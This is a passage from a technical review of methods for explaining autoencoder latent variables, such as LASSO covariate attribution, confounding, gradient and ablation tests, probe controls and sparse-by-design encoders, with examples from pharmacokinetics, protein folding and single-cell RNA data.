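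Wilming and colleagues consider it an error to credit x₂ because they define a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. That definition suits a researcher who wants to learn about the data. But a method that gave x₂ zero importance would mislead a researcher who wants to know what the encoder does with its inputs.

### Confounders and missing covariates

Confounding is a common threat to causal claims about external covariates. It occurs when a third variable affects both the covariate and the measured data, or affects the data and is only correlated with the covariate. Suppose a second drug m slows the clearance of tacrolimus, older patients take it more often, and age itself has no effect. Let age and m have variance one and a correlation of 0.5, and let z be 0.8m plus unrelated noise, so that age and z have a covariance of 0.4. If the covariates include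 age but not m, the LASSO gives age a coefficient of 0.3 at λ = 0.1. Data from more patients would make this coefficient more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to zero.

If the analyst adds m to the list, the LASSO gives it a coefficient of 0.7 and drops age. In general, when the true relationship is z = βₐ·age + βₘ·m + noise, an unpenalised regression on age alone estimates

βₐ + βₘ · Cov(age, m) / Var(age).

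The second term can also hide a real effect. If βₐ is −0.3 in the example, the sum is −0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1, and the LASSO coefficient of age is zero at λ = 0.1. Adding m to the list changes the coefficient of age to −0.1. When a relevant covariate is missing, both zero and non-zero coefficients can therefore be misleading.

Adding every available measurement can make the LASSO drop covariates that affect the curves. If the tacrolimus list also included each patient's log clearance, and z were linear in the log elimination rate, the LASSO would select clearance and, with enough data, drop genotype, age, albumin and haemoglobin. These four affect the curves only through clearance, so they add no information once clearance is known. A pharmacologist who wanted the total effect of genotype would have to leave clearance out. The analyst needs a view of what causes what to choose the covariates, and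 the regression can't provide it.

Random assignment supports a causal claim much better. If a trial randomly assigned patients to morning or evening doses, dose time would not be systematically related to their age, their other drugs or anything else about them before assignment. An association between dose time and z would then be evidence that dose time affects the concentration curves.

### Changing the inputs

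When the covariates are encoder inputs, the analyst can test the encoder's response directly. The simplest test is the gradient screen from the previous section, in which Trizio and colleagues score each input i by its sensitivity,

rᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ |∂z/∂xᵢ| σᵢ,

where the derivative is taken at each case j, N is the number of cases, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of the input. For the encoder that returns the first scale's reading, the derivatives are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so the test identifies the right input even though the two readings are equal in the data.

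Averaging sensitivity over all cases can hide differences between groups, so Trizio and colleagues also average it separately for each metastable state. In one example, a network distinguishes whether a small molecule is bound to its host. The network is highly sensitive to two descriptors of the water inside the host's pocket when the molecule is unbound, but has low sensitivity to them when it is bound.

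A large gradient can describe how a network would behave on inputs that never occur. Suppose two readings, x₁ and x₂, are equal for every patient. An encoder that computes 11x₁ − 10x₂ then gives the same output as one that returns x₁, but its derivatives are 11 and −10. Training does not remove this difference, because the two encoders have the same error on every training case. With ordinary gradient descent, the part of the first-layer weights that responds only to x₁ − x₂ keeps its random starting value. A gradient can also be near zero because the output has levelled off, even though a larger change in the input would change the output.

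Ablation replaces an input with its average, or shuffles its values between cases, and measures how much z changes. For the encoder that computes x₁ − x₂ in the suppressor example, setting x₂ to its average produces a mean squared change of 1, equal to the variance of z. Shuffling x₂ produces a mean squared change of 2, because z then contains both the case's own disturbance and another case's. Both methods give the encoder pairs of readings that no longer share a disturbance, and such pairs may never have appeared in the training data. For molecules, the changed distances may be physically impossible.

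Ablating inputs one at a time can also miss redundancy. If an encoder returns the larger of two readings and the readings are equal, lowering either one alone doesn't change the output, so both look irrelevant even though lowering them together would change it.

An analyst can check whether the changed inputs are still close to the training data. Trizio and colleagues suggest training several networks from different starting points and treating disagreement between their outputs as a sign of extrapolation. In a toy system with three states, they trained the networks on two of the states, and the outputs disagreed strongly in the third. These outputs were comparable because the networks had to place the two known states at fixed values. With ordinary autoencoders, the analyst would first have to align the latent spaces.

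Local tests can also show that the most important covariate changes from one region of the data to another, which a single set of linear coefficients can't. *Deep learning of committor and explainable artificial intelligence analysis* (Mori, Okazaki and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on alanine dipeptide, a small molecule that switches between two shapes. A network trained on 2,000 configurations learned to predict the committor from the sines and cosines of 45 dihedral angles. The researchers applied LIME and SHAP to 30 configurations near each stable state and 30 near the transition state. Both methods ranked the angle φ highest near the stable states and the angle θ highest near the transition state.

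A linear regression on the same data gave its two largest weights to the sines of φ and θ. It therefore found the right pair of angles, but as Mori and colleagues point out, global coefficients can't show that θ becomes more important than φ where the molecule crosses from one shape to the other.

### Attribution for the whole latent vector

These tests explain one output at a time, and single latent dimensions may be arbitrary. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, extend them to the whole latent vector. For a case x with latent vector f(x), they define

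g(x̃) = Σₖ fₖ(x) fₖ(x̃),

where x̃ is any input and f(x) stays fixed. The function g returns a single number, so the analyst can apply an existing attribution method to it, provided that the method's scores are linear in the function it explains. A latent dimension counts for more if it has a large value for the case in question.

If an encoder returns z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = x₂, and a patient has inputs (2, 1), then g(x̃) = 2x̃₁ + x̃₂. Multiplying each derivative by the patient's own input gives scores of 4 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. They add up to 5, the squared length of the patient's latent vector. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove more generally that if the original method's scores add up to the model's output minus a baseline, the label-free scores add up to the squared length minus a baseline. Rotating the latent space leaves g, and therefore the scores, unchanged. The joint regression with its group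 penalty shares this invariance, but the label-free method applies to individual cases.

The scores depend on the origin of the latent space. A patient whose latent vector is zero gets a score of zero for every input, however strongly the encoder responds to that input. Adding a constant to every latent and letting the decoder subtract it would change the scores without changing any reconstruction. Crabbé and van der Schaar motivate the weighting with activation functions for which zero means a neuron is inactive, but in a VAE zero is usually the average. The method also inherits the problems of whichever attribution method it extends, including the sensitivity of gradients to directions absent from the data.

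They also found that disentangling the latents more strongly did not seem to make the attribution maps of individual latents easier to interpret.

### Changing the latents

Changing a latent dimension shows how it affects the decoder's output. Chow, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting drug polypharmacology from cell morphology readouts using variational autoencoder latent space arithmetic*, trained VAEs with ten latents on 588 measurements of the shape and texture of lung cancer cells treated with drugs. For each latent, they decoded two artificial cases, one with that latent at +3 standard deviations and one at −3, with all the others at zero. They then compared the two outputs to see which measurements the latent influenced. In one type of VAE, the first latent mainly influenced measurements of a mitochondrial stain in the region of the nucleus. In a β-VAE, five of the ten latents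 had little effect.

This procedure compares only two extreme points, so it misses a measurement that rises equally in both directions. If the decoder's output contains a z² term, that term is the same at +3 and −3 and cancels when the two outputs are subtracted. Fewer than 0.3% of values from a normal distribution lie that far from the mean, so the decoder may also be extrapolating at these points.

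*Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* deals with unrealistic latent values by passing the decoded output back through the encoder. Let hₖ(z) be latent k after decoding and re-encoding z, and let z′ be z with latent j replaced by a new random draw. The response of latent k to latent j is Mⱼₖ, where

Mⱼₖ² = ½ E[(hₖ(z′) − hₖ(z))²].

If the latents have variance one, Mⱼⱼ is near 1 when the decoder preserves the new value of latent j, and near 0 when changing that latent has no effect that the encoder can detect. When Mⱼⱼ is near 0, a LASSO may find a clear association between latent j and age even though latent j hardly influences the network's output. Large values of Mⱼₖ for two different latents suggest that they should be interpreted together, for example because they jointly encode an angle.

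Latent interventions complement input tests but don't replace them. They can show that changing z₁ flattens the concentration curve, but not which inputs or patient characteristics caused z₁ to vary.

### Information that the network does not use

Researchers who study language models have a similar problem with probes (classifiers trained on a network's activations). *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed that a network can encode linguistic properties that its task does not require, and therefore distinguishes the information a representation contains from the information a model relies on. Likewise, a LASSO coefficient for age shows that z carries some information about age, but not that the decoder relies on it.

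Another possibility is that the probe itself learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this with control tasks, in which each word has a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can succeed only by memorising the labels. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. For predicting parts of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo, the results were:

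| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network probe can also memorise arbitrary labels, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives a similar warning about probes with low selectivity.

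*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controlled baselines but criticises the design of this one. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but the control gives it the same label everywhere, which makes the task easier and less natural. More recent controls copy the structure of the data more closely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which intermediate states of a language model's reasoning lead to a correct answer. Earlier states lead to correct answers more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers examined beat this control.

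### Shuffled covariates and random encoders

The equivalent control for LASSO attribution shuffles the rows of the covariate table, so that each patient's z is paired with another patient's covariates. This breaks every link between the covariates and z but preserves the correlations between covariates. The analyst then repeats the whole analysis, including the choice of λ. The control matters most when there are many covariates. With 927 shuffled contacts and 1,000 independent snapshots, an unpenalised regression would reproduce about 93% of the variance in z on the snapshots used for the fit.

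We can also use shuffling to choose λ, by setting it above the λmax of most shuffled datasets. With 10,000 patients and nine uncorrelated columns of variance one, λmax would be below about 0.028 in 95% of shuffles. In the tacrolimus calculation, genotype, age and haemoglobin are well above this threshold, and albumin, at 0.041, would exceed it in about 90% of samples. Shuffling does not protect against an irrelevant covariate that correlates with a relevant one, because it breaks both relationships at once.

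For simulations, shuffling individual snapshots would destroy the similarity between neighbouring snapshots and make chance correlations look too small. Shifting the whole covariate series in time relative to z avoids this. The analyst can also shuffle snapshots within each metastable state, like the control that shuffles labels within a position. In the previous section's example with z = x³ and two states, this would lower R² only from 0.96 to 0.91, because the gap between the states remains.

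Shuffling tests whether z is related to the covariates, but not whether training created the relationship. To test that, the analyst can replace the trained encoder with an untrained one that has the same architecture and random weights. Hewitt and Liang describe such random representations as a complement to control tasks. An untrained encoder is a function of its input, so its output can be strongly associated with the covariates. For example, if it computes a random weighted sum of its inputs, a LASSO on those inputs reaches an R² near 1 at a low λ. A plausible list of covariates and a high R² are therefore not evidence that the network has learned anything.

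In the tacrolimus study, the four true covariates act only through clearance. Any encoder whose output varies roughly linearly with log clearance, even an untrained one, should therefore give them the same order of importance once the columns have variance one. An encoder that responded more strongly to clearance would let the LASSO detect more of them, but the order would not change. The selected set is therefore evidence about the patients, but provides very little evidence about what the VAE learned. Repeating the analysis with a random encoder as a control would show whether training the VAE had made the covariates easier to find.

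One useful way to compare trained and random encoders is to count the covariates the LASSO needs to reach a given R². If it needs three contacts to reach 0.9 for a trained encoder and fifteen for most of 100 random encoders, training has probably produced the simpler relationship. One random encoder is not enough, because its weights may be concentrated on a few inputs by chance.

Another control is to train the model as usual, but on data whose structure has been removed. Chow and colleagues did this with VAEs by shuffling each measurement independently. On their main dataset, the standard VAE had a reconstruction error of 0.0039 with real data and 0.0088 with shuffled data. On a dataset of individual replicates, however, the errors were 0.00145 and 0.0014, so the standard VAE did no better on the real data, and there would be little reason to interpret its latents.

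### Sparsity or mechanism

A covariate can pass all these tests and still not give a scientist an explanation. Researchers who use machine learning to find equations often call a model interpretable if it has few terms. Rowan and Doostan (2025) dispute this usage in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*. All 16 papers they classify associate interpretability with sparsity, and only two also require the terms to have a known physical mechanism.

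Sparsity is valuable because many successful physical laws are short, and because a scientist can read a short equation, see how its output changes with each variable, and notice where it would give absurd predictions. Researchers in the field often cite Kepler's laws of planetary motion as a model for what their methods should discover.

Rowan and Doostan argue that the same example supports the opposite view. Kepler's laws were compact and predicted well, but he did not know why they held. They say the laws became interpretable only about 70 years later, when Newton derived them from mechanics and gravity. They also imagine a regression that returns u = λ₁F − λ₂F². If F is the force on a beam and u is how far it bends, an engineer recognises a linear elastic response and a stiffening effect. The equation is just as sparse when F is hours of study and u is a test score, but then nobody knows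 what the two terms represent. They propose that a model is interpretable if it follows from basic physical principles, or is an empirical part of a model that does.

They accept that, under this definition, a newly discovered basic principle isn't interpretable, because it can't be derived from anything more basic. They also concede that sparsity is still useful when the mechanism is unknown, because a later theory is more likely to reproduce a short equation than a neural network with thousands of weights.

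The two single-descriptor LASSO models of chignolin folding are equally sparse and equally accurate, but one uses a contact that is part of how the protein folds, while the other uses a side-chain angle that is a byproduct of folding. This difference concerns the protein's mechanism. To explain the network, one needs to know how the encoder computes its output, and that computation could depend on the side-chain angle even though the angle does not cause the protein to fold.

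## Networks with covariate selection built in

LASSO attribution approximates a trained encoder. A more direct approach is to limit which inputs the encoder can use while it trains, so that the selected set is part of the network. If no path leads from an input to z, changing that input cannot change z in any case. This works only for covariates that the network receives, and it requires training a new network, so it does not explain one that the researcher already has.

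### Removing every path from an input to a latent

In a linear encoder, each input has one weight for each latent dimension, and setting that weight to zero disconnects the two. With a hidden layer, an input can reach a latent dimension through any hidden unit, so setting a few scattered weights to zero may not disconnect any input from any latent dimension. Allerbo and Jörnsten (2021), in *Non-linear, Sparse Dimensionality Reduction via Path Lasso Penalized Autoencoders*, penalise all the paths between an input and a latent dimension together.

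The value of a path from an input to a latent is the product of the absolute weights along it. The strength of the connection between the two is the square root of the sum of the squared path values. Suppose an input has weights of 3 and 1 to two hidden units, and those units have weights of 1 and 4 to the latent. The paths have values of 3 and 4, so the connection has a strength of 5. The penalty is proportional to the sum of these strengths over all connections, which makes it a group LASSO with one group of paths for each pair of input and latent.

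If the strength is zero, every path contains a zero weight, and Allerbo and Jörnsten prove that the derivative of z with respect to the input is then zero everywhere. The derivative can also be zero everywhere when the strength is not zero, for example when two hidden units compute the same value and have weights of 1 and −1 to z, so that their contributions cancel.

Ordinary gradient descent makes penalised weights very small but almost never exactly zero. Path LASSO therefore follows each gradient step with a second step that shrinks the connections and sets the weakest to zero, much as the soft-threshold formula does. Training has three stages. The first has no penalty. The second adds a penalty that is weaker for connections that were strong in the first stage, as in the adaptive LASSO. The third drops this penalty to undo the shrinkage of the remaining connections, but keeps the removed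 ones at zero. An extra penalty spreads the connections across the latents.

Allerbo and Jörnsten applied this to 31,225 newsgroup posts on four topics, using scores for 100 words as the inputs. With two latents and only nine connections, one latent had "team", "hockey", "better" and "probably" on its negative side and "space" on its positive side. The second had "window" and "hi" on one side and "god" and "church" on the other. The encoder uses only these nine words. Hockey and space flight aren't meaningful opposites; they share an axis because the network represented four topics with two latents, placing one topic at each end of each axis.

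### A linear connection that limits the hidden weights

Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, give each input a direct linear connection to the output, alongside an ordinary network with hidden layers. Let θⱼ be the weight of input j on the direct connection and Wⱼₖ its weight to unit k in the first hidden layer. Training minimises

loss + λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|, subject to |Wⱼₖ| ≤ M|θⱼ| for every j and k.

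If θⱼ is zero, all the hidden weights of input j must be zero, so the network ignores that input. At M = 0 only the linear part remains, and the method is the ordinary LASSO. A very large M gives an ordinary network without feature selection. The default is M = 10. Training starts from a network that uses every input and then raises λ in small steps until no inputs remain. This produces a path of networks with little more computation than training one.

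This design can keep an input that the LASSO would drop. If the target is x₁², the best straight line in x₁ is flat. LassoNet can still give x₁ a small θ, which allows hidden weights up to ten times as large. The hidden units can then produce the curve and cancel the linear term that θ adds.

Lemhadri and colleagues also describe an unsupervised version that reconstructs its own inputs. It uses one group penalty for each input, so it selects a single set of inputs for the whole network rather than one for each latent dimension. The direct connections run from the inputs to the reconstructed outputs, bypassing the hidden layers, so an input can be selected because it predicts other inputs linearly, even if it contributes nothing to the compressed representation. The selected inputs suffice to reconstruct the data, so they are useful for deciding what to measure, but they don't show what any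 latent dimension represents.

### Growing an encoder one gene at a time

The boosting autoencoder gives a separate list for each latent. Hackenberg, Brunn and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing structural assumptions into dimensionality reduction for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, designed it to find small sets of genes that characterise groups of cells. Its encoder is linear, its decoder is an ordinary neural network, and training works as follows:

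1. Set all the encoder weights to zero and the decoder weights to random values.
2. For each latent dimension, compute how z would have to change in each cell to reduce the reconstruction error fastest. This is the negative gradient of the error with respect to z.
3. Standardise these desired changes and find the gene whose expression has the largest absolute covariance with them. Add 0.01 times that covariance to the gene's weight.
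4. Update the decoder by gradient descent, then return to step 2.

If the desired changes have a correlation of 0.6 with gene A and 0.5 with gene B, gene A's weight rises by 0.006 and gene B's does not change. Each round adds at most one gene to a latent, so the number of rounds limits how many genes the latent can have, as λ does in the LASSO.

Without a further constraint, several latents could end up with the same genes. Hackenberg and colleagues therefore regress the desired changes for one latent on the other latents and use only the residual in step 3. A gene enters the latent only if it contributes something that the other latents lack.

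They tested the method on 1,525 neurons from mouse visual cortex, with 1,500 genes and ten latents. The encoder never received the cell types, but most latents matched a specific type, and their top genes included known markers of it. One latent repeatedly picked out a small group of cells that the original study had labelled as various kinds of neuron. Its top genes, *Gpr17* and *Cd9*, mark oligodendrocyte precursors, which are not neurons. The original labels for those cells may therefore be wrong, a possible error that was easy to notice because each latent had a short list of genes.

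To measure stability, Hackenberg and colleagues trained the network 30 times with different starting weights in the decoder. They found 54 genes that the encoder selected in more than 80% of the runs. Of these, 20 were neural markers from the earlier study, 11 were markers of non-neural cells, one was a neurotransmitter receptor gene, and 22 were not on that study's lists. The 1,500 genes included 90 of the neural marker and receptor genes, so 54 genes chosen at random would include about three of them, whereas the 54 recurring genes included 21.

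The test is lenient in two ways, though. Every run used the same data, so the result doesn't show which genes would be selected from a new sample of neurons. A gene also counted as selected if it had a non-zero weight in any of the ten latents, so it could move from one latent to another between runs and still count as perfectly stable.

In another test, they replaced the most frequently selected genes with noise genes and retrained. The main groups of cells remained visible even after replacing a substantial fraction of the informative genes. This suggests that the representation is robust, but it weakens the attribution, because it implies that other genes can replace the selected ones. The selected genes are sufficient to separate the cell types, but many of them aren't necessary.

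Many of the encoder's non-zero weights are small after training, so Hackenberg and colleagues choose the top genes by sorting the weights by absolute value and cutting the list at the largest drop. If the absolute values were 1, 0.9, 0.85, 0.3 and 0.25, they would report three top genes, although the encoder uses five.

### Covariates inside a conditional VAE

For drug data, Perazzolo and Grisan put the LASSO penalty inside a conditional VAE, a VAE whose encoder and decoder both receive extra information about each case. In their earlier tacrolimus study, the network received only the concentration curves. In the CVAE–LASSO, the covariates pass through a layer with weights W_c, and the output of that layer goes to the encoder and the decoder. Training minimises

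reconstruction error + β · KL + λ‖W_c‖₁,

where ‖W_c‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights in that layer only.

They simulated patients who had taken dorzagliatin, a diabetes drug. Perazzolo and Grisan give the equations for clearance, central volume and the duration of absorption as

CL = 10.4 · (weight/69)^0.255 · (AST/18)^−0.103 · (age/55)^−0.135

V = 80.6 · (weight/69)^0.553 · exp(−0.170 · sex)

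D = 0.418 · exp(0.816 · food),

here with the logarithms rewritten as powers. AST is a liver enzyme measured in the blood. The network trained on 300 simulated curves, a realistic number for a clinical study, and had 13 covariates and two noise variables to choose from. A separate set of 2,000 curves tested the reconstructions.

Age, weight, sex and food kept the largest coefficients at every λ. The clearance equation also includes AST, so these four don't quite match the covariates in the simulation, although the abstract describes them as matching. AST isn't obviously the weakest of the five, since clearance is 20% lower at the highest simulated AST than at the lowest, and 17% lower in the oldest patients than in the youngest. Perazzolo and Grisan don't give the spread of the AST distribution, which determines how much AST varied between typical patients. With a median of 18 and a range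 of 8 to 74, most values must lie near the bottom of the range, and min–max scaling compresses such a covariate. That could explain why the network missed AST, but the study is still another case of a false zero rather than a full recovery of the right set.

The selection also depends on a cut-off. Perazzolo and Grisan count the covariates with coefficients above thresholds between 0.001 and 0.003, and report that the count falls and then levels off as λ rises. A cut-off is necessary if training uses ordinary gradient descent, because the weights then don't reach exactly zero, but the analyst has to choose it as well as λ.

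If λ gradually removed useful covariates, the reconstructions should get worse as it rises. They don't:

| λ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute percentage error | 1.99% | 1.98% | 4.78% | 2.81% | 2.80% | 2.27% | 2.81% | 2.58% |

The error is highest at λ = 0.25, and the strongest penalty gives a lower error than four of the weaker ones. Some of this could be variation between training runs, because the study reports one set of errors for each λ and no repeats. The architecture also suggests that the network may be able to avoid the penalty and that it may not need the covariates, but the study tests neither explanation.

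### Evading the penalty by rescaling

Some hidden units return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For such a unit, let w₁ be the weight from a covariate x and w₂ the weight to the output. When x and w₁ are both positive, the unit contributes w₁w₂x to the output. The weights (1, 1) and (0.001, 1,000) therefore give the same output, but an L1 penalty on w₁ alone is a thousand times smaller for the second pair. If later weights can grow without limit, training can make the penalty arbitrarily small without dropping any covariate.

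Zou and Tian (2026), in *GRIP2*, describe this problem for networks that use first-layer weights to measure the importance of each input. Their solution is to add a penalty on the squares of the later weights. In the example, suppose the data call for a product w₁w₂ = P, and the total penalty is λ|w₁| + (γ/2)w₂². The cheapest way to achieve the product costs

1.5 · λ^(2/3) · γ^(1/3) · |P|^(2/3).

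A larger effect now incurs a larger penalty, as it should, but only because γ is above zero. The penalty also grows more slowly than λ, since raising λ eightfold only quadruples it. In *Validation-Free Sparse Learning*, van Cutsem, Sardy and Ma (2024) instead rescale each row of the later weight matrices to length one, so that those layers can't compensate for small first-layer weights.

Path LASSO largely avoids the problem, because doubling one weight on a path and halving the next leaves the path's value unchanged. Shrinking z and enlarging the decoder's weights could still evade a penalty on the encoder alone, but Allerbo and Jörnsten group the encoder's paths from an input to a latent with the decoder's paths from that latent back to the input. If both sets of paths have a strength of 1, the group's penalty is proportional to √2, or 1.41. Halving the encoder's strength and doubling the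 decoder's would raise this to 2.06.

LassoNet does not penalise the later layers. Lemhadri and colleagues argue that these layers need no penalty, which is correct for excluding inputs, because an input with θⱼ = 0 cannot enter the network. But shrinking θ and the first hidden layer together, while enlarging the later weights, would still reduce the penalty on the remaining inputs. The training algorithm probably limits this, because it shrinks each θⱼ by a fixed amount at each step. A very small θⱼ therefore soon becomes exactly zero, possibly before training reaches the rescaled solution.

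The CVAE–LASSO objective penalises only W_c, so it has the same loophole, and the small coefficients give some reason to suspect that the network uses it. The continuous covariates run from 0 to 1, so a covariate with a weight of 0.003, just enough to pass the highest cut-off, can change the output of its layer by at most 0.003. It can noticeably affect the curve only if later layers amplify that change. Dividing W_c by ten and multiplying the next layer's weights by ten would move a weight of 0.01 to the lowest cut-off without changing the reconstructions. Reporting the later weights, or how much the reconstructed curve changes when a covariate changes, would show whether the network uses the loophole.

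### When the network already has the curve

The encoder of the CVAE–LASSO receives the whole concentration curve as well as the covariates. In principle, it can pass everything the decoder needs through z, so W_c could be zero without making the reconstruction worse. A covariate that affects the curve could therefore still have a weight of zero, because the curve already supplies the information the decoder would need from it.

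The KL term has the opposite effect, because it penalizes information in z but not information that the decoder gets directly from the covariates. If β is large enough, the best solution is for the decoder to take what it can from the covariates and for z to carry only the rest. The equations that Perazzolo and Grisan print have no random terms, so the five covariates determine each curve completely, and z could in theory carry no information.

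A large coefficient therefore doesn't mean what it did in the tacrolimus study, where it showed that a covariate predicted the latent representation. Here it may mean that the network has removed that covariate's information from the latent representation. W_c also feeds both the encoder and the decoder, so a large weight doesn't show which of them uses the covariate. The method could still be good for finding covariates that influence drug concentrations, which is its stated purpose, but it doesn't attribute z to covariates. Training the same network without covariates, or with shuffled ones, would show how much the covariates contribute to the reconstructions.

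### The cost in accuracy

Restricting the inputs can make the representation worse, and how much worse depends on the number of latents. Allerbo and Jörnsten compared the share of test-data variance reconstructed by path LASSO with that reconstructed by an ordinary autoencoder.

| Data | Latents | Connections kept | Path LASSO | Ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 2 | 9 of 200 | 13% | 24% |
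| Newsgroup posts | 4 | 46 of 400 | 20% | 33% |
| Newsgroup posts | 25 | 102 of 2,500 | 55% | 60% |
| Images of faces | 5 | 3,770 of 15,000 | 57% | 73% |

With 25 latents, using about four words per latent reconstructs the data nearly as well as using all 100. With two latents, the sparse network loses almost half of what the ordinary one reconstructs. With so few latents, each has to combine many inputs, so an analyst who wants both few latents and few covariates per latent has to give up accuracy. When path LASSO kept nearly all the connections, it matched the ordinary autoencoder or came within a percentage point, which suggests that the loss comes from the sparsity rather than the training method.

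Lemhadri and colleagues used LassoNet to select 50 inputs from each of six datasets, then trained a new classifier on each selection. On smartphone motion data, cutting the inputs from 561 to 50 lowered accuracy only from 85.3% to 84.9%. On recordings of spoken letters, cutting them from 617 to 50 lowered accuracy from 95.3% to 88.5%.

The boosting autoencoder uses a linear encoder. Hackenberg and colleagues compared its latents with the first ten principal components by clustering the cells 20 times with each. The median silhouette score, which measures on a scale from −1 to 1 how well cells fit their own cluster compared with the others, was 0.41 for the boosting autoencoder and 0.43 for PCA. The two sets of clusters largely agreed. Using short gene lists therefore barely worsened the clustering in this dataset. PCA is also linear, so the comparison doesn't show what a nonlinear encoder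 would have added. Hackenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a linear encoder can limit reconstruction in large, complex datasets. Adding layers would help, but the weights would then no longer show what each gene contributes.

Another design avoids this loss by giving up sparsity. *siVAE* (Choi, Li and Quon, 2023) trains a second encoder and decoder that place the genes in their own latent space, and lightly penalises any difference between a gene's measured expression in a cell and the product of the cell's and gene's latent positions. On 177,376 cells from fetal liver, the siVAE latents separated cell types about as well as those of an ordinary VAE, while two methods with linear decoders did significantly worse. Because every gene has a loading on every latent, a researcher gets a ranking of genes but still has to choose a cutoff.

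### Which assumptions the designs secure

Built-in selection helps most with the last of the five assumptions behind LASSO attribution, that statistical dependence reflects dependence inside the network. In path LASSO and the boosting autoencoder, an input with no connection to z can't affect it. The boosting autoencoder also fully satisfies the assumption that the sparse linear model is close to the encoder, because the sparse linear model is its encoder. Path LASSO has no linear model to check. It identifies the inputs to each latent, but describing the shape of their effects requires gradients or other tests.

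A sparse encoder still explains only how z depends on the inputs. Choi and colleagues found that attribution methods gave very different results for the encoder and the decoder of the same network, and they argue for interpreting the decoder. The boosting autoencoder imposes sparsity only on the encoder, so a latent that depends on five genes can influence the reconstruction of hundreds.

A sparsity penalty also gives some support to the assumption that single latent dimensions are the right units, because it favours some axes over others. Suppose an encoder computes z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = x₂, so its absolute weights add up to 2. Rotating the latents by 45 degrees would require four weights of absolute value 0.71, which add up to 2.83, so an L1 penalty on these weights favours the original axes. The favoured axes are those that need the fewest inputs, and these may not be the most meaningful ones,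 as the hockey and space example shows. The penalty in LassoNet's unsupervised version doesn't favour particular latent axes, because it applies to each input's use in the whole network.

The zeros correctly show which inputs the network ignores, but this is a narrower result than the LASSO's, which describes the data. A gene that the encoder ignores can still have a correlation of 0.99 with z if it closely resembles one that the encoder uses. The number of selected inputs also still depends on λ. Van Cutsem and colleagues report that LassoNet tends to keep a large fraction of the inputs when cross-validation chooses λ, for the same reason that the LASSO selects too much. They instead simulate pure-noise outcomes and choose the λ at which the network would select nothing 95% of the time. On each of 14 real datasets, this selected fewer than 20 inputs, with competitive accuracy. In Lemhadri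 and colleagues' own example, the LassoNet with the lowest test error selected 12 of 13 real housing variables and one of 13 noise variables. They advise testing selected features separately because the method provides no measure of significance.

Building selection into the network does the least to support the assumption that the same covariates would be selected again. As with the LASSO, a small change in the data can change which of two nearly identical covariates the network keeps, and so can different starting weights. Zou and Tian point out that when inputs are highly correlated, the penalty strength can also determine which of them the network selects. They found that averaging over several random starts at one fixed setting did little to solve this, so their method averages the first-layer weights over many penalty strengths during training. The 30 runs of the boosting autoencoder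 all used the same settings and the same neurons, so they could have consistently selected one gene when a slightly different number of training rounds, or another set of mice, would have led to a different one.
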